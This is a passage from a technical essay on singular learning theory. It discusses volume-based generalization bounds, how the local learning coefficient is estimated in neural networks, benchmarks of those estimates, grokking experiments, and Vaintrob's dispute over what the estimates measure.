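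A model without redundant parameters shows what the optimizer can add. Take the earlier linear model u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ with target x₁, independent inputs and a single training example, which every point on the line u₁ + u₂ = 1 fits. If the weights are limited to values between −2 and 2, a random point on the line has an average population loss of 2. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (½, ½), where the loss is ½. Here volume has no preference for small weights, and all the benefit comes from starting at zero and moving along the gradient. (The average of the random solutions is also (½, ½), so a Bayesian average would do just as well.)

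### A guarantee for random solutions

Random fitting networks do generalize under some conditions, as Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved for ReLU networks of width W and depth D. They draw the parameters uniformly from all the settings within fixed bounds that fit the n training labels to a precision τ. They assume that a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, reproduces the target to within τ/2. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the random network is wrong by more than τ is then at most of order

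wdWD/n,

apart from logarithmic factors. The argument compares two volumes:

1. The small network fits inside the large one in many ways. In each layer, w units copy the small network, and their connections from the other units must be close to zero. This restricts about wW weights per layer. The remaining weights, nearly W² per layer, are free.
2. The good settings therefore fill at least a fraction of about q^(−wWD) of the parameter space, where q measures how precisely the restricted weights must be set. Errors can grow from layer to layer, so log q can be proportional to d.
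3. A network that is wrong on a share t of inputs fits n random examples with a probability of at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is below e^(−tn). On average, the bad settings that survive fill no more than this fraction of the space.
4. Once tn is well above wWD log q, good settings outnumber bad ones among those that fit.

The exponent wWD corresponds to λ and is the number of weights that have to take particular values. For W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the network has about 10 million weights, and the bound becomes useful once n is well above 300,000. Constants and logarithms would raise the 300,000 figure.

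Madhow and Wang also allow some wrong labels, which earlier results for deep networks with continuous weights did not. If a share s of the labels is wrong, a random network that fits all the labels has an error of at most about W·s on the true target. At a width W of 1,000, this bound is informative only if fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong. Both bounds get worse as W increases, so they limit how much harm extra width can do but don't show that it helps. This is compatible with Peleg and Hein's finding that width helped SGD but made no difference to random networks.

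### The volume around a trained network

For networks too large for guess-and-check, Scherlis and Belrose directly estimate the volume of a region around the trained weights. A point is in the region if the network's predictions stay almost the same on average along the straight line from the trained weights to that point. They measure the change in predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and the region's volume by the probability that random starting weights would fall inside it.

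The basic method for estimating the volume of a low-loss region picks random directions and measures the distance r to the region's edge along each. In N dimensions the volume is proportional to the average of r^N, so a few very flat directions account for nearly all of it, and random sampling almost always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose report that the basic estimate is typically too small by millions of orders of magnitude. They improve it by sampling flat directions more often, using curvature information that the Adam optimizer already stores. The improved estimate is still more likely to be too low than too high.

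For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability of randomly drawing a network within 0.01 nats of the trained one is about 1 in 10^(360,000,000). This is equivalent to specifying each of its 31 million parameters to about 12 decimal digits, more than the 7 or so that a standard 32-bit number holds, so precision alone cannot explain the figure. Trained weights can lie far from typical starting weights, which lowers the probability, and the estimate may also be far below the true volume.

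Comparisons between networks are more informative than the absolute number. Scherlis and Belrose found smaller volumes around networks that had overfitted and generalized badly, and found that the volume shrank as a language model trained. Both results fit the volume hypothesis, but they do not show that SGD found good solutions because those solutions have more volume around them. If simple functions also fill more volume, a bias of SGD towards simple functions would produce the same correlation.

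Their measure gives the volume at one chosen tolerance, while λ gives the rate at which volume shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero. The volume also depends on the constant C, and therefore on the curvatures, which can matter a great deal at the tolerances trained networks reach. Two networks with the same λ can have very different volumes, and at a fixed tolerance a network with a larger λ can even have a larger volume than one with a smaller λ.

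## Measuring degeneracy in trained networks

Computing the learning coefficient λ exactly requires a change of coordinates that resolves the singularities of the loss, and for most networks nobody can find one. Researchers instead estimate λ near the trained weights w*, and call this the local learning coefficient. Lau and coauthors devised the standard estimator, which moves the weights randomly around w* and measures how much the training loss rises.

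### How the estimator works

The set of points with a loss below some cutoff is hard to sample in high dimensions. The usual solution, described in *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025), is to replace the sharp cutoff with a weight exp(−nβL_n(w)), which makes high-loss points rare instead of excluding them. Here β is an inverse temperature, and 1/(nβ) takes the place of the permitted excess loss ε. A second factor, a Gaussian centred at w*, keeps the samples close to the trained network.

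The average loss under this weighting gives λ. If the volume with excess loss at most ε is proportional to ε^λ, then the density of volume at excess ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Multiplying by e^(−tε), with t = nβ, gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/t, so λ is nβ times the mean excess loss. For example, the loss cw² averages 1/(2t) for any steepness c, and w⁴ averages 1/(4t), which match the earlier values of λ, 1/2 and 1/4.

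Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, set out the procedure:

1. Start at w* and record the loss.
2. Compute the gradient g on a random batch and change w by −(α/2) · [nβg + γ(w − w*)] + √α · ξ. Here α is the step size, γ is the strength of the pull back to w*, and ξ is a vector of standard Gaussian noise.
3. Repeat this many times, discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest.
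4. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

The usual choice is β = 1/log n. With a million examples, β is about 0.072 and nβ about 72,000, so a mean rise of 0.001 in the loss gives an estimate of 72.

### Using the training loss for a population quantity

The coefficient λ is a property of the population loss L, but every step of the procedure uses the training loss L_n. Watanabe proved that with β = 1/log n, the estimate is correct on average as n goes to infinity, if w* is a local minimum of L and the conditions of his theory hold.

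The factor 1/log n keeps the sampler slightly above the sampling noise. The sampler explores excess losses of order (log n)/n, while the noise is about as large as the excess when the excess is of order 1/n. By the earlier noise estimate, a point with an excess loss of (log n)/n has a total excess of log n over the whole sample, with noise of about √(log n). For a million examples, these are about 14 and 4, so the margin is modest and grows slowly with n.

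Even for a non-degenerate model, the estimate has a small error at finite n. If w* is the population minimum, L_n(w*) is on average d/(2n) above the minimum of L_n. This lowers the estimate by a fraction 1/log n, which is about 7% for a million examples.

With too few examples, the error can be much larger. In the linear model u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ with independent inputs, L curves in both directions, so λ = 1. With a single training example, L_n is flat along a line, so the estimator would return about 1/2. Similarly, if a network has memorized a small training set, the estimator can overstate how degenerate the population loss is at that point.

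### Settings that change the answer

The pull γ hides weak curvature. In a direction with curvature h, the estimator adds

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ),

which is close to ½ only if h is well above γ/(nβ). With γ = 1 and a million examples, a direction adds half its full contribution at a curvature of about 0.000014. Lowering nβ or strengthening the pull removes more of the weakly curved directions from the count.

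The temperature affects the result even without a pull. The table gives the values a perfect sampler would return for four losses, with all parameters between −1 and 1.

| Loss | λ | Estimate at nβ = 10⁴ | Estimate at nβ = 10⁸ | Estimate at nβ = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| w⁴ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| a²b² | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| w⁴ + 0.0001w² | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

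The estimate for a²b² approaches its limit very slowly because of the logarithm in the volume law. The last loss is the earlier example whose exponent depends on the scale, so its estimate is lower than that of a²b² at the two smaller values of nβ and higher at the largest.

The baseline in step 4 causes another difficulty. In the middle of training, w* is usually not a minimum, so the sampler can find lower losses nearby. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) derives the resulting estimate for an exactly linear loss. If the slope is s and the pull keeps samples within a radius of about r, the estimate is −(nβ)²r²s². For nβ = 1,000, r = 0.1 and s = 0.01, the estimate is −1, although λ can never be negative.

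Imai proposed an estimator of λ that needs no baseline. The gamma distribution above has variance λ/t², so multiplying the variance of the loss by (nβ)² also gives λ. On the straight slope this estimator returns +1 instead of −1, which avoids the impossible negative value, but the slope still affects the estimate. The variance also includes noise from evaluating the loss on random batches. Cai removes that noise by evaluating each sampled point on several batches and subtracting the variation among them.

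Cai tested the correction on five training runs of a small network on MNIST digits, and it changed the outcome. At epoch 40, batch noise made up an estimated 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. The uncorrected values fell between epochs 40 and 100 in all five runs, while the corrected values reached a low point in mid-training and then rose. Across four radii, the corrected values fell early and rose late in 19 of the 20 combinations of run and radius. A changing slope could cause part of this reversal, so the reversal is not clear evidence of a change in degeneracy.

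### Accuracy in deep linear networks

Deep linear networks provide a test because Aoyagi derived a formula for their λ in 2024. A network with ten layers of width 1,000 has 10 million parameters, so a minimum without flat directions would have λ = 5 million. For a target matrix of rank 300, the formula gives 389,750, about 8% of that.

The lowest λ on the set of minima occurs where every layer has the same rank as the target. Lau and coauthors had compared estimates at random minima with this value, which is only a lower bound on λ at those minima. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead constructed minima whose exact λ they could calculate. They tested 100 networks in each of four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, with up to 40 layers. Each run used a million examples, γ = 1 and 50,000 steps, and averaged over only the last tenth of the steps.

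They compared plain Langevin sampling, the procedure above, with four variants. Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but many runs of plain Langevin sampling diverged at the step sizes that gave accurate averages. Two variants that adapt the step size for each parameter, as RMSProp and Adam do, were accurate over a wider range and varied less between networks. These two variants also ranked pairs of networks correctly more often, which matters when researchers follow the estimate through training.

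The errors also depended on the type of minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared the most degenerate minima with more typical ones in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. Plain Langevin sampling was accurate at typical minima but gave values that were too low at the most degenerate ones. The two adaptive samplers gave systematically high values at typical minima, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this.

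No theorem guarantees that the sampling works in such networks. Most convergence proofs require the slope of the loss to grow no faster than the distance from some point, but the loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N. On the loss w⁴, for example, a gradient step of size s multiplies w by 1 − 4sw². Once w² exceeds 1/(2s), each step moves w farther from zero, so one unusually large noise step can make a run diverge. Runs that stay near w* avoid this, but nobody has proved how long runs stay there or how well they represent the region while they do. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem.

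The benchmark also covers only one kind of degeneracy. In a deep linear network, 2λ always equals the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set of minima. For the loss w⁴, which has one parameter and a single minimum, that difference is 1, but 2λ is only ½. Good results in linear networks therefore do not show that the sampler is accurate when the loss grows more slowly than quadratically away from all its minima.

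In a more realistic test, Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated the coefficient of single attention heads in a four-layer transformer with roughly 4 million parameters. The true values are unknown, so they checked whether the estimates agreed across step sizes. The curves over training were consistent with the RMSProp-style sampler but not with plain Langevin sampling. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp-style sampler failed visibly, whereas plain Langevin sampling could return plausible but wrong numbers.

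### Estimates during training

A change in the degeneracy estimate during training can reveal a change in the network that doesn't show in the loss. Hoogland and coauthors tracked the estimate in small transformer language models. They used its rises and falls to divide training into stages, and these changes coincided with new linguistic abilities. Wang and coauthors applied the method to individual attention heads to see when each one specialized. According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, researchers have used this approach on language models with up to 100 million parameters. In these studies, the estimate and the network's behaviour changed together, but the change in degeneracy may not have caused the change in behaviour.

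In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly starts to generalize. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied this in a network that adds numbers modulo 53. The network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units with the activation z², and about 163,000 parameters. They trained it on 40% of the 2,809 possible sums, with 100 random seeds.

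Training accuracy reached its maximum early, while accuracy on the held-out sums stayed low. The estimate rose to a peak and then fell as held-out accuracy jumped, although the sampler used only training examples. Cullen and colleagues interpret the fall as a move from a memorizing region with a high λ to a generalizing region with a lower one. They found similar curves for other moduli, widths, learning rates and weight decay strengths. Runs with larger learning rates had a lower peak and a shorter delay before generalization.

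The trace of the Hessian followed the estimate until the network generalized, and then rose while the estimate kept falling. The formula for the pull suggests how this can happen. A direction adds at most ½ to the estimate however steep it becomes, but its contribution to the trace grows in proportion to its curvature. So if fewer directions affect the outputs but the remaining ones become steeper, the estimate falls while the trace can rise.

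Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for λ, but these do not by themselves predict the fall. For a memorizing network with frozen input weights, they put λ between about 2,800 and 27,136. For the generalizing network, their reference value is higher, at 80,896. They allow for a lower value if the final network effectively uses fewer units, but it would have to use 343 or fewer for its λ to drop below 27,136. The reference value is also too high for this task. It is meant to be half the number of independent ways the weights can change the outputs. With 2,809 inputs and 53 outputs for each, there are at most 148,877 such ways, so λ could be at most about 74,400.

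The evidence for the fall therefore comes from the sampling, and its settings were unusual. Cullen and colleagues used nβ = 30, whereas the standard rule gives about 160 for their 1,124 training examples. With their γ of 5, a direction makes half its full contribution at a curvature of 0.17, compared with 0.03 under the standard rule. They treat the absolute values as dependent on the estimator and compare only values measured with the same settings.

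### A network that learns zero

Dmitry Vaintrob accepts that these estimates measure the size of a low-loss region at a chosen scale, and that this size affects generalization. In a 2026 essay, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, he disputes the claim that they mainly reflect the geometry of a singularity. (SLT is singular learning theory.) His example is a network with 128 hidden units and 256 parameters,

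f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x),

whose input is Gaussian with variance 1 and whose target is always zero. If every output weight aᵢ is zero, the input weights are free, so λ is at most 64. Vaintrob originally took 64 as the limiting value.

His argument that practical estimates are much lower goes as follows:

1. Write f as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family that is orthogonal for Gaussian inputs. The population loss is then the sum of the squared coefficients. Since tanh is odd, only odd degrees appear.
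2. For weights of ordinary size, the squared coefficient of degree k is roughly proportional to exp(−π√k).
3. A term smaller than about 1/n hardly affects a measurement made with n examples. Degree k therefore matters only once log n exceeds π√k, which leaves about (log n)²/(2π²) odd degrees.
4. Each of these adds at most ½, so the estimate can be at most about (log n)²/(4π²).

This bound is about 5 for a million examples and 19 for 10¹². It reaches 64 only at about 10²² examples, so Vaintrob concluded that the singular limit is out of reach even for this tiny network. He also ran the sampler at a range of temperatures, and the estimate grew roughly as (log n)². The free energy would then grow as (log n)³, whereas the singular theory predicts growth proportional to log n. He warned that sampling at low temperatures is unreliable and that the measurement may be flawed.

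### The corrected limit and the replies

A commenter pointed out that the true limit is much lower than 64, and Vaintrob agreed. Watanabe had also written to him about the mistake. The following scaling argument shows why the limit is so low:

1. Require all 128 input weights to be of size t or smaller, with t well below 1. This leaves a share of about t¹²⁸ of the volume.
2. Expand f in powers of x. The coefficient of x^(2k+1) is proportional to a₁b₁^(2k+1) + … + a₁₂₈b₁₂₈^(2k+1), which has a size of about t^(2k+1).
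3. Now require the j lowest coefficients to be as small as the next one, t^(2j+1). This reduces the volume by a further factor of t^(j(j+1)).
4. The loss is then about t^(2(2j+1)), and the volume is about t^(128 + j(j+1)). Dividing the exponents shows that λ is at most (128 + j² + j)/(4j + 2).

For j = 0 this gives 64, but for j = 11 it gives about 5.7. For a general width W, the lowest value is about ½√W. Vaintrob replied that he had found a rough lower bound of the same order.

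The correction weakens the example considerably. Step 4 of Vaintrob's argument allows the estimate to reach 5.7 at about 3 million examples, which is a realistic number. He maintains that the basic problem remains, because the free energy stays below the singular prediction until n is very large. That is true for wider networks, since with 10,000 units the limit is about 50, and the same bound does not reach 50 until n is about 10¹⁹.

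The commenter accepted this but noted that it depends on λ growing with width, which does not happen in a linear network with one hidden layer. With one input, one output and a zero target, λ is ½ for any number of hidden units. Vaintrob agreed and added that λ is similarly low for activations whose power series has few nonzero terms.

His essay already exempts linear networks, shallow networks with quadratic activations on highly symmetric tasks, and models with only about 20 parameters. The deep linear benchmark and the grokking experiment both use networks of these kinds, so their results are compatible with his objection and provide little evidence about whether estimates in transformers reflect a limiting singularity.

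Vaintrob also argues that exact singularities are fragile. In the abx network, for example, a small change in c removes the crossing but hardly affects a measurement too coarse to resolve the resulting barrier. High measured degeneracy therefore does not require an exact singularity. He expects exact singularities to be rarer when the data or activations are less regular.

Another commenter pointed to work by Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet, who treat the estimates as measurements of a truncated population loss, which leaves out patterns in the data too weak for the sampler to detect. On their account, the estimate still describes the geometry of a loss surface, but a simpler one than L. Similarly, the coarse estimate of 0.25 for the loss w⁴ + 0.0001w² is exactly right for w⁴. Vaintrob replied that truncation simplifies the training signal, whereas his argument is about which of the network's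 own degrees of freedom matter at a given scale. When the target is zero, for example, the data contain no pattern to leave out.

The three views predict different results if someone repeats the estimate at the same weights with larger and larger nβ:

- If practical estimates already reflect the limiting singularity, they should stay nearly constant, apart from slow logarithmic changes like those for a²b².
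- If they describe a truncated loss, they should stay constant for a while and change when another pattern in the data becomes detectable.
- If Vaintrob is right, estimates for wide nonlinear networks should keep growing over the whole practical range, roughly as (log n)² when the target is zero.

The last two predictions are hard to tell apart if many patterns become detectable in close succession. Apart from Vaintrob's own run, the experiments above mainly varied other settings. Hitchcock and Hoogland varied the step size, Cai varied the radius, and Cullen and colleagues kept the sampler's settings fixed.
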